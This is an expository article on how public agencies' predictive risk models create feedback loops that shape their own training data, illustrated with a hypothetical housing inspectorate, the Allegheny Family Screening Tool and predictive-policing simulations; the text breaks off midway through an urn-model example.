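# Feedback loops when a public agency predicts outcomes it controls

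## How an agency's predictions come to shape their own evidence

Public agencies use machine-learning models, fitted to past records, to decide where to direct their attention. Such a model turns the data an agency already holds about a person, household, business or place into a score, usually an estimate of how likely some event is. Police forces use scores to choose which streets to patrol, and child protection agencies use them to choose which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Benefit, tax and immigration authorities use them to select claims, returns and visa applications for closer checking. In all these fields, the agency helps produce the event it predicts. For example, a tax authority finds the underpaid tax, and an immigration officer issues the refusal. Acting on a prediction can therefore create the record that later seems to confirm it. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which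 acting on predictions changes the data the agency uses to build or judge its later predictions.

A hypothetical city housing inspectorate is responsible for 10,000 rented buildings and has enough staff to inspect 1,000 a year. It trains a model on its own inspection records to predict whether a building will have a safety violation in the coming year. The event being predicted is the *target outcome*, and the *label* is the value recorded for that outcome, yes or no, for one building in the past records. The model learns which building ages, numbers of tenant complaints and numbers of earlier violations tend to go with a yes.

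A model gives a building on Mill Street a score of 82 out of 100, which puts it near the top of the list. An inspector visits with the score printed on the worksheet and finds a loose handrail on the stairs. Some inspectors would just mention this to the landlord, but this one writes it up as a violation. The database records the violation, and the building's count of earlier violations goes from one to two. In January the inspectorate *retrains* the model, which means fitting it again on newer cases, and the Mill Street building is now one of the examples of a dangerous building. Its next score is 88. The building next door has the same loose handrail, but it scored 35, so no inspector came and the database has no record of the condition of its stairs.

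The strength of this feedback loop depends partly on how the inspectorate uses the score. *Prioritising* means using the score to set the order or depth of work, while staff make the decision itself on other grounds. *Gating* means using the score to determine, by rule or by default, whether the agency investigates, approves or refuses a case. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write the typical gating rule as a threshold, where the agency acts if the estimated risk R(X) of a case with recorded characteristics X exceeds some number t. The agency may set t according to its budget or by weighing false alarms against missed cases. In practice, prioritising can become gating. If the inspectorate works down a ranked list and runs out of staff at building 1,000, it has used the score to rule out visits to the other 9,000, whatever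 its manual calls the procedure. *Score blinding*, a separate choice, means withholding the score, and sometimes the fact that a model flagged the case, from the staff who decide it. On Mill Street, the worksheet would omit the score of 82.

### Three routes by which a prediction confirms itself

The Mill Street case mixes three mechanisms. They need separate names because a safeguard that blocks one of them can leave the others open.

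The *detection route* exists because an agency finds outcomes only where it looks. Suppose the eastern and western halves of the city have 5,000 buildings each, and one building in five has a violation in both halves. The inspectorate visits 750 buildings in the east and finds 150 violations, and visits 250 in the west and finds 50. If the database treats every unvisited building as clean, the recorded rate is 3 per cent in the east and 1 per cent in the west, and an inspectorate that follows a model fitted to those labels will send even more inspectors east. The urn model of policing, which is based on the probability theory of drawing coloured balls, describes how far this shift can go.

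An analyst can avoid that error by fitting the model only to visited buildings, where the rate comes out at 20 per cent on both sides. A subtler problem, *selective labels*, remains because the agency has recorded outcomes only for the cases it chose to examine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formally stating the problem in machine learning in 2017, and relates it to verification bias in medicine, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, so estimates of how well a cheaper test works rest on an unrepresentative group. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare, policing and financial auditing among the fields where researchers have found the same problem.

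Whether visited buildings can stand in for unvisited ones depends on how the agency chose which ones to visit. Liu and colleagues set out two standard conditions for learning from past decisions. First, every kind of case must have had some chance of each decision, or P(D = d | X = x) > 0, where D is the decision and X the recorded characteristics. Second, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the decision must not have depended on anything unrecorded that is also related to the outcome. Strict gating violates the first condition, since a rule of "no visit below 50" yields no labels for buildings that score below 50. An inspector who stops at a building because of an unrecorded smell of gas violates the second. In some fields, the missing label does not exist even in principle. For example, a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail until trial has no opportunity to miss the court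 date.

In the *decision route*, the outcome is an official's decision, and the score influences it. Such outcomes include a visa refusal, an upheld allegation of neglect, and a child's removal from home, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania predicts. The loose handrail on Mill Street is another example, because a worried inspector and a relaxed one would have labelled the same stairs differently. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish what decision-makers care about, such as danger to tenants, from the recorded proxy that a model predicts. They also distinguish targets that depend on the decision from targets that do not, and find more sources of bias in the first group. Visiting every building would eliminate the detection route but not the decision route. Score blinding prevents the 82 from influencing the inspector's judgment but has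 no effect on which buildings inspectors visit.

In the *history route*, the agency records past contact in a file and uses that file as input to the next score. This does not require retraining: if an inspectorate froze its model for ten years, the Mill Street score would still rise once the count of earlier violations went from one to two. A visit that finds nothing does not raise the score if the input counts violations, but it does if the input counts visits or complaints. Even visits chosen by lottery add such entries to the file, although they also supply labels from places the agency would not have chosen by score.

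### The general theory

A weather forecast does not shape its own evidence by any of these routes. Liu and colleagues borrow a parable from Kleinberg and colleagues about a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which is useful if it rains but has no effect on the rain. Rainfall can also be measured whether or not anyone acted on the forecast, so the labels are complete, and yesterday's forecast is not among the physical conditions that produce today's weather. The economist Oskar Morgenstern drew this contrast in 1928. According to *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024), he held that in the physical world, unlike the social one, predicting an event has no causal connection with its occurrence. Very long-range forecasts are an exception, since climate forecasts influence policies that affect future weather.

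Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was hopeless with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. Machine learning ignored the problem until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues proposed a framework called *performative prediction*, for predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed. The standard theory assumes a fixed population of cases. The framework replaces it with D(θ), the population of cases that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The error that matters is then

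PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)),

the model's average error on the cases that its own deployment brings about. Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to make the error small. One is learning, which means fitting the existing cases better. The other is steering, which means moving the cases towards the predictions.

Retraining can settle at a stable point, a model that looks optimal on the data generated under it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the incoming data counts against the model, although a better one may exist. So if the inspectorate retrains every January and the model barely changes, that is weak evidence that the model is right.

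By design, the framework does not specify how deployment changes the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) fills this gap by reviewing 24 papers and sorting the loops in them into five types, according to which part of the process the final decision feeds back into. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), restates these five types. The table applies them to the inspectorate.

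| Type of loop | What the decision changes | In the housing inspectorate | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the model at all | Tenants stop complaining because earlier complaints led nowhere | Outside the three |
| Individual | The real characteristics of the person or place | A landlord makes repairs after a visit | Often self-cancelling |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | A visit adds an entry to the building's file | History |
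| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | Only visited buildings have labels | Detection |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | An inspector who has seen the 82 writes up the handrail | Decision |

The match is loosest in the last row. Pagan and colleagues illustrate the outcome loop with a lender who charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The lender's decision can affect whether borrowers actually default, whereas an inspector swayed by a score may change only what is recorded. Several loops can run at once, but the paper specifies that there is no ML model loop if a case enters the training data with its label regardless of what the agency decided. Likewise, the outcome loop closes only if someone reuses the outcome, for example to retrain or test the model. An agency that never retrains its model but publishes accuracy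 figures can therefore still have an outcome loop.

### Why high accuracy is no defence

The accuracy that agencies often cite in response to criticism can come from predicting their own habits. Baumann imagines a model that predicts reoffending as well as the historical data allow. Its accuracy would not correct for judges having released few people from some group, or for police having been more likely to catch reoffenders from one group than from another.

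A small calculation from Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic's tutorial makes the point sharper. Put it in terms of an office that upholds or dismisses allegations, and let the model's only input be worthless: X is +1 if the file number is odd and −1 if it is even. Left alone, officials uphold half of each kind. The model gives the chance of an upheld allegation as 0.5 + θX, and officials lean towards the score with strength ε, so that they actually uphold a file with probability 0.5 + εθX. The model's average squared error works out as

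0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ².

If officials ignore the score (ε = 0), any θ other than zero increases the error, as it should. Once ε exceeds one half, more extreme predictions have smaller errors instead. With ε = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the model predicts "upheld" for every odd file and "dismissed" for every even one, and is right nine times in ten.

Retraining on the newest records would shrink θ from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.32, and eventually towards zero, because these officials follow the score only partly. But the measured error rises with each retraining, from 0.10 towards 0.25, so an office that picked its model by measured accuracy would keep the original, which sorts people by file number. If officials follow the score completely (ε = 1), retraining leaves θ unchanged, so the arbitrary rule persists.

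*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial example from medicine. A hypothetical hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they go without treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with it, and the gap in survival between the two groups widens. The model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not, is as good as before or better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen across a class of simple cases, in which the old policy treated either everyone or no one and the new policy bases treatment on a single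 yes-or-no characteristic.

Calibration, another common test, is no better. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 30 per cent chance, the event happens in about 30 per cent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when predictions shape outcomes, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and was therefore useless for making decisions. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy potentially "a paradoxical notion" when predictions shape outcomes. Accuracy is still informative when the score could not have influenced the labels, but agencies seldom have many such labels.

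### Loops that cancel themselves

A prediction can also make itself wrong. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will return soon after discharge, and a high score can trigger follow-up care that keeps them at home. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

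Inspection agencies usually hope for the first kind of result. Pagan and colleagues discuss a model of an inspector with too few staff to cover every site, in which incidents rise at sites that get no attention and fall elsewhere in proportion to inspection. If the Mill Street landlord hears that a visit is coming and repairs the boiler, the city has prevented a violation, but the model's prediction looks wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find the same pattern when no one received treatment before and the model directs a helpful treatment to high-risk patients. The model's discrimination, meaning its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients, gets worse after deployment. An agency that judged the system by that measure alone might shut down a system that worked.

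When the agency retrains the model on these clean visits, buildings like this one get lower scores, the visits stop, and the landlord has less reason to maintain the boiler. At the same time, the detection route may be raising recorded violations in the east because more inspectors go there, while real violations fall because landlords expect them. The inspection records alone do not separate these effects, because a clean visit after a score of 82 is labelled "no" whether the prediction was wrong or the landlord repaired the boiler.

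## Check who produces the outcome being predicted

Before anyone fits a model, an agency can find out how exposed it will be to these loops by tracing how the outcome label was recorded in one past case, which takes no statistics. The agency chooses a case with a "yes" in the outcome column and lists, in order, every person whose act was necessary before that "yes" could enter the database. It then marks the people who work for the agency, and separately marks those who could have seen the score when they acted.

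If agency staff are on the list, the label partly measures the agency's own habits, even if the agency never deploys a model. If someone on the list had seen the score, the prediction could have influenced its own label. It also helps to list who produces a "no", which often comes about differently. The violation on Mill Street required a manager to schedule the visit and an inspector to write up the handrail, and both had the score. If the database counts the building next door as clean, nobody had to do anything to produce that "no". Dates also matter, because nobody can have seen a score if the label is older than the model.

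The table traces seven outcomes. "Agency" means the body that runs the model. A benefit advance is an early payment to a claimant waiting for their first regular payment.

| Outcome | Whose acts it needs | Who works for the agency | Who could have seen the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster placement | Person who reports, call screener, investigator and supervisor, judge | All but the first and last | Screener; investigator unless blinded |
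| Substantiated allegation (one that the agency's investigation upholds) | Person who reports, screener, investigator | Screener, investigator | Screener; investigator unless blinded |
| Repeat hotline call | Person who calls again, hotline worker who logs the call | Hotline worker | Nobody who decides whether to call |
| Visa refusal | Applicant, visa officer | Officer | Officer |
| Declined benefit advance | Claimant, caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker |
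| Arrest | Sometimes a victim or witness, commander who assigns patrols, officer | Commander, officer | Commander, officer |
| Hospital admission | Person who brings the patient, doctor, clerk who codes the cause | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

The visa and benefit rows are the simplest because the outcome is the agency's own decision. A model trained on visa refusals predicts which applicants officers will refuse. Refusal records don't show whether those applicants would have overstayed. Foster placement has the longest chain, and a Pennsylvania county has spent a decade defending its choice to predict placement.

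### The Allegheny tool and its first two outcomes

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county uses the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to *screen in* the report, meaning to open an investigation. The tool shows them a score from 1 to 20, and the county sets default decisions for some high and low scores.

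The score ranks children by predicted risk. Each number covers about 5 per cent of the child records in the development data, so a score of 20 places a child in roughly the top 5 per cent. If a report names several children, the screener sees only the highest of their scores.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) gives the developers' own account. They began with 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each covering one child in one report. They built more than 800 candidate variables from neighbourhood poverty data and the files of the child protection agency, the county jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioural health services (treatment for mental illness and addiction). They kept 112 of those variables.

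Choosing the outcome was harder, because the developers wanted to estimate the risk of future harm to a child if the county did nothing. Measuring that directly would require records of children for whom the county had done nothing, but it had investigated about half of the reported children. Substantiated allegations were unsuitable because substantiation has no very meaningful definition for neglect-type reports. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are more objective, but only 21 children had died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report.

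That left two outcomes, and version 1 had a model for each:

- placement in foster care within two years, if the county screened the report in;
- another report within two years (a *re-referral*), if the county screened it out.

In the historical records, 13 per cent of children screened in entered foster care within two years, and 53 per cent of those screened out were reported again.

The "if" clauses matter because the developers fitted the placement model only to children whose reports the county had screened in, so a child whom nobody investigated did not count as safe. The problem of selective labels remains, however. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) reports that screeners had historically relied heavily on what the caller alleged. Version 1 left the allegation out of its inputs, so two children with identical inputs could differ in the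 allegation that had led to one of them being investigated. Version 2 added the allegations.

### Why version 2 predicts placement alone

Version 2 replaced the original in late 2018 and dropped the re-referral score. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives repeatedly call the hotline with the same complaint. Incoming reports were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted further reports over-represented Black children. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added no information beyond the placement score. Screeners also found the cases it ranked highly seemed less suitable for investigation.

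These are mostly good reasons, although the last is weaker. A model that has to match screeners' judgment of which cases deserve attention will tend to reproduce their habits.

The change also removed the more independent of the two outcomes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes re-referral as independent of the county's child welfare system because reports come from the community. That is mostly right, since the caller has not seen the score and usually does not work for the child protection office. But many reports come from institutions. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed, a category labelled "agency" made 22 per cent of the neglect-type reports, the largest share, followed by relatives at 17 per cent, schools at 13 per cent and law enforcement at 12 per cent. A family already in contact with services probably has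 more people around it who might report it.

### Whether a judge makes placement independent

Critics object that placement measures what the child protection system does to a family, which may differ from what happens to the child. NCCPR, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, makes this objection in *In child welfare, where do ethics reviews come from?* (2022). The group attacks a California model, whose development Putnam-Hornstein led, because its accuracy was measured by substantiated allegations and foster placements. NCCPR calls this "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because, if the system is quicker to report Black families, substantiate allegations against them and remove their children, the model will learn to treat Black families as dangerous.

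The county has never claimed that placement is the same as harm. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of its human services department, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that the real worry was serious abuse and neglect, for which "there's not a perfect predictor". Vaithianathan and colleagues say it is a valid concern that the model may be predicting the system's response.

The county argues that the agency does not decide the response alone. A judge determines placements, and the parents, children and county all have lawyers, so the department concludes in its FAQ that the outcome is "reasonably independent of the County child welfare system".

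Before a case reaches that judge, a county investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case. According to Allies for Children's *A Glimpse at the Child Welfare System*, anyone may file the petition that asks a court to take charge of a child's care, but the county agency most often does. Dauphin County's *Juvenile Court Services* describes the same division of work elsewhere in Pennsylvania: the agency prepares the petition and court reports, every party may present evidence, and the judge decides.

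Leaving aside the few petitions from other people, the chance of placement after an investigation is therefore a product:

P(placement) = P(agency seeks removal) × P(judge agrees, given that the agency asks).

The judge controls only the second factor. Suppose children in two neighbourhoods are in equal danger, but investigators seek removal in 20 per cent of cases in one and 10 per cent in the other. If judges refuse one request in five everywhere, the recorded placement rates are 16 and 8 per cent, and the first neighbourhood still looks twice as dangerous. To close the gap, judges would have to refuse 60 per cent of the requests from the first neighbourhood. They have no obvious way to know that they should, because they don't see the comparable families for whom the agency made no request. This also means that courts can refuse a mistaken request but can rarely correct a mistaken decision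 not to make one.

The label may also be set before the lawyers are involved. In a case that reached the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2022), a county agency applied for emergency custody of a child on 17 May 2021. The trial court granted the application the same day and scheduled the first hearing for 20 May. An auditor would want to know whether a placement that lasts only until such a hearing counts as a "yes" in the training data.

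The available evidence on how often judges refuse comes mostly from other places. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that the head of New York City's child welfare agency told the city council that judges had sent children home, under supervision, in 20 to 25 per cent of emergency removals. Judges there did not simply approve every removal, but the agency's choice stood in at least three out of four cases. James Bell Associates' *Understanding Judges Reasonable Efforts Findings* (2025) found no judge in its sample who had ruled that an agency failed to make reasonable efforts to prevent a removal. This was an exploratory study at a few sites, and the ruling concerns the agency's efforts, a narrower question than whether the child should leave home.

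Judges may have reasons both to defer to the agency and to question it. NCCPR (2018) argues that a judge can approve hundreds of removals without risking their career, but that overruling the agency once could end it if the child then came to harm. In the county's favor, guidance from the Pennsylvania Office of Children and Families in the Courts (2025) requires judges to seek facts that the parties have not supplied. However, even a judge who asks good questions learns only about the families in court.

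Placement numbers can also change quickly when the system changes. In New York City, the agency removed fewer than half as many children between April and June 2020 as in the same months of 2019, according to Law360's *Pandemic Exposed Excessive NY Child Removals, Attys Argue*. Friedman and Rohr (2023), in *Reducing Family Separations in New York City*, argue from the agency's data that this did not compromise children's safety. But they advocate keeping removals for extreme cases, and abuse may have been harder to detect during lockdown. Even so, the underlying danger to children is unlikely to have halved in one spring. A model trained on those months would have learned to predict a much lower "risk" for similar families.

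The county's position is much stronger on the other question, who could have seen the score. Investigators and caseworkers do not see it. The labels behind version 2 run only to 31 July 2016, just before the tool went live, so they reflect the system's earlier practices and no score could have influenced them.

Newer outcomes lack that protection. Since August 2016, screeners who have seen the score have decided which families get the investigation that usually comes before a removal. Evaluators have nevertheless used later agency actions to judge the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if no new report came within two months. Rittenhouse and colleagues find that false positives and false negatives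 both fell for Black and White children after the county introduced the tool, but they define these errors by later removals.

### The check against hospital records

In response to the objection, the developers looked for an outcome that the county does not produce. They linked the county's reports to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Of 64,371 children named in reports between April 2010 and May 2016, about a quarter had visited the emergency department or been inpatients there between 2002 and 2015. The developers sorted children by the highest placement score each had received.

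The department's 2017 report gives the rates at the two ends of the scale. Among children aged 7 to 17, 0.65 per cent of those who scored 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury, about 21 times the 0.03 per cent among those who scored 1. For physical assault the rates were 3.14 and 0.18 per cent, or 17 times as high. For accidental falls they were 5.25 and 3.79 per cent, or 1.4 times as high.

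The result for falls is the most informative, because falls should show a similar gradient if high-scoring children simply used the hospital more, and they barely do. The placement score therefore carries information about serious harm, not only about the system's behaviour. Deaths and near-deaths support the same conclusion. On average, a rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of placement went with a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of a death or near-death, which is half the average rate of 0.1 per cent.

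However, it is easy to read too much into the 21-fold ratio. More than 99 per cent of the children who scored 20 had no recorded self-harm visit. Self-harm is also not the same as maltreatment by a parent. Version 1 used behavioural health records as inputs, and a history of mental illness could predict self-harm in a teenager whose parents had done nothing wrong.

The headline rates also count hospital visits both before and after the report, so an injury could have prompted the call that produced the score. Children with a report in the two years *before* a self-harm visit had a mean score of 14.5, while those with a report in the two years *after* one had a mean of 17.0. For accidental falls, the mean was 12.0 both before and after. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects the injury's effect on the score. But the mean before a self-harm visit was well above the mean for falls, so the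 score contained some information about self-harm before the visit.

For version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues dealt with the ordering problem by also counting visits only after a report. They compared children with a high-risk report (a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under) with everyone else. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a visit in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the other group. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

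| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These ratios are far smaller than 21, partly because they compare a broad high-risk group with all other children rather than the two extremes. All three injury associations are weaker for Black children. One would expect this if, for Black families, placement depended more on the system's behaviour and less on danger, but differences in hospital use could produce the same pattern.

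The cancer row is a placebo test. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so a score that tracks maltreatment should not predict it. Vaithianathan and colleagues see no strong correlation and conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. The ratio for all children supports this conclusion, since its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.95 to 1.61, includes 1. But the ratio for non-Black children is 1.68, with an interval from 1.16 to 2.43, which excludes 1. It is also slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury in the same group. Childhood cancer is rare and this may be chance, but part of the association in that group may come from which families use the hospital.

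The hospital check also can't show how much of a score reflects danger and how much reflects the county's past attention to a family. If two homes are equally dangerous but one has a thick county file and the other has none, a model could rank the home with the file far higher and still show a strong correlation with injuries across thousands of children.

### Inputs that families cannot shed

That thick file is the subject of *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audit that Gerchick and colleagues presented at the 2023 FAccT conference on algorithmic fairness. The ACLU obtained nearly the same 2010–2014 records that the developers had used for version 2, along with the weights of the model in use in July 2021. The county had not commented on the findings when the paper appeared.

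The audit concentrates on "ever-in" inputs, which record whether a person has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. The jail input does not depend on the charge or on whether the person was convicted, and nothing the person does later can change it from yes to no. It applied to 65 per cent of reports involving Black households and 40 per cent of other reports. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27 and 9 per cent.

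This is the history route, with other agencies' records added. The county says that a score is not permanent because it changes as the underlying data change, which has some merit for child protection records. Earlier reports count as inputs whether or not the agency upheld them, but state rules require an unfounded report to be deleted after one year and 120 days, while an "ever-in" jail record remains.

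Gerchick and colleagues then refitted the model without these inputs. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed scores higher than one who was not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dropping every "ever-in" input reduced the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Dropping only the juvenile probation data also reduced it to 0.737, and cut the share of affected families labelled high risk by more than 10 per cent.

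So the permanent "ever-in" inputs added almost no accuracy in predicting removal. The audit does not test how well either model predicts injury. Dropping these inputs narrowed the racial gap only slightly. In reports that named five or more people, the model recommended investigation for 47 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the inputs, the gap was still 15.6 points. Larger households are more likely to get a high score because the county uses the highest score of any child in the report, and each additional person may have an old jail or probation record.

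The audit also raises the question of how anyone can assess the tool's errors when the tool predicts future agency actions and itself influences whether a child is removed. It does not measure this feedback loop, which could arise only in versions of the tool trained or tested on removals since August 2016.

### Which outcome the tool predicts now

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, currently describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A reader could reasonably conclude that the county has switched to predicting a new outcome.

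According to the technical descriptions, however, the tool predicts a child's court-ordered removal, which the county interprets as "harm." In a research summary published in April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the tool estimates the probability of safety issues so significant that a judge will order the child's removal within two years, and that versions after the first predict only removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) also describe the outcome as court-ordered removal within two years if the county screens the report in.

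A screener who believes that a score of 19 means a high chance of harm has a reason to investigate regardless of what the caller said. If the screener knows that it means a high chance of removal, they might first ask why the county removes children from families like this one. Anyone approving or auditing a system should ask for the rule that decides which database records count as a "yes", including the dates it covers, and rely on that rule over any prose description.

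### Choosing between imperfect outcomes

A good target outcome is independent of the agency, common enough to learn from, and close to what the agency cares about. Each of Allegheny's candidates failed at least one of these criteria. Deaths and near-deaths are close to what matters and hard for the agency to influence through its record-keeping, but 21 cases are too few to build a model when the placement model alone had 71 weighted inputs. Re-referral was common and fairly independent, but it counted custody disputes. Placement was common and closer to serious harm, but it depended on the agency's own staff at almost every step.

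An agency could train its model on injuries recorded by hospitals instead of placements. That label would depend less on the agency's own decisions, but injuries are less common than placements, exclude neglect that causes no injury, and are known only for children whose records can be linked. The model's measured accuracy would probably be lower, partly because it would no longer include success at predicting the agency's own habits.

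Moving away from agency data has drawbacks, however. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* reports on a model that predicts child abuse and neglect from public health insurance claims alone. It caught 98.5 per cent of the cases but correctly cleared only 9.5 per cent of the other children, which would make it useless to a call screener. Its AUC was 0.62, against 0.78 quoted for the Allegheny tool. The two models differ in both their inputs and their outcomes, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the choice of outcome.

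The usual compromise is to train on the common outcome and keep the independent one for checking. Some of the same researchers did this in New Zealand. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein trained a model on substantiated findings and then compared its scores with injuries and deaths. This approach is sensible and probably the best available to most agencies, but they have to repeat the check once staff begin to act on the scores. Both of Allegheny's validations used hospital records that end in December 2015, about eight months before the first screener saw a score.

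## Calculate whether the predictions will reinforce themselves

An agency whose staff help produce the outcome it predicts also needs to know whether the resulting loop will grow, settle or cancel itself out. For the detection route, in which an agency finds outcomes only where it looks, the agency can work out much of this with simple arithmetic. Researchers have developed this arithmetic furthest for policing, where departments use software that predicts the location of crime to help decide where to send officers.

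### The ratchet argument

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made an early version of the argument in *Against Prediction* (2007), a book about profiling, which means choosing whom to stop or search by a trait associated with higher rates of offending. Shalizi's *Harcourt contra divinationem* describes the book's mathematical model, in which police can tell a minority from the majority and members of the minority are more likely to be offenders. The question is whether police should profile the minority.

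Harcourt warns of a "ratchet effect", which he defines as a "disproportionality that grows over time" (quoted in Diggit Magazine). The disproportion is between the people who commit offences and those who are arrested, fined or imprisoned for them.

Suppose two groups are equal in size, and group A commits 60 per cent of the offences. If police divide their stops evenly, A accounts for 60 per cent of arrests, which matches its share of offences. If police then divide each year's stops in proportion to the previous year's arrests, A receives 60 per cent of stops in the second year. Arrests that year are in the ratio 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.4, so A's share rises to 69 per cent. A year later it is 77 per cent, although neither group's behaviour has changed.

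Harcourt also argues that profiling can increase crime if the profiled group responds less to policing than everyone else does. In a review of the book, Moskos finds this idea intriguing, but "more as theory than as practice". That criticism doesn't affect the ratchet arithmetic, because offending stays fixed in that calculation.

### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tried the idea on real police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that marks small squares of a city map for patrol. For each square, it estimates the rate of crime at time t as

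μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's usual rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the estimate by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed ω. The model began as a way of predicting aftershocks from earthquakes. It has no information about crimes that nobody recorded.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on Oakland drug crimes. They chose drug crimes because health surveys estimate drug use independently of the police. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, says in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the records covered 2010 and 2011 and included incidents that led to no arrest. For comparison, Lum and Isaac combined census data with the National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each area.

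Police records of drug crime in Oakland varied far more between areas than estimated drug use did. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard as elsewhere. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which reused the data, compares the busiest area with a randomly chosen one. Police recorded 609 incidents in the first and 7 in the second, a factor of 87, while the estimated numbers of daily drug-use incidents were 3.69 and 2.36, a factor of 1.6.

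The algorithm sent simulated patrols back to the areas that already had many records. When Lum and Isaac also assumed that officers would find additional crime there, the algorithm recommended those areas even more.

One objection is that people do not always use drugs where they live. HRDAG replies that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that the feedback result doesn't require accurate estimates. The second point is right, because the loop requires only that discoveries enter the data. But the claim that the records were badly wrong to begin with does depend on the estimates. The study was also entirely a simulation, and The Markup (2021) notes that it used none of PredPol's actual predictions.

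### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues worked out mathematically why the patrols kept returning. They called the result a *runaway feedback loop*, in which attention increasingly concentrates on some places or groups, out of proportion to their true rates.

The model is an urn containing one red ball for each recorded incident in district A and one black ball for each in district B. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

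Let p be district A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a visit to A or to B discovers a crime. The average number of balls added per day is then

- p·a for district A, and
- (1 − p)·b for district B.

District A's share of the new records is p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b). This is larger than p whenever a is larger than b, so new records tend to raise A's share, p, until it reaches 1.

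Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, each district starts with 50 records, and officers make 100 visits per round. In round one, each district gets 50 visits, which produce 15 records in A and 10 in B. The totals are now 65 and 60, so A gets 52 per cent of the next round's visits. In round two, A's 52 visits produce 15.6 records on average and B's 48 produce 9.6, which raises A's share to 54 per cent.

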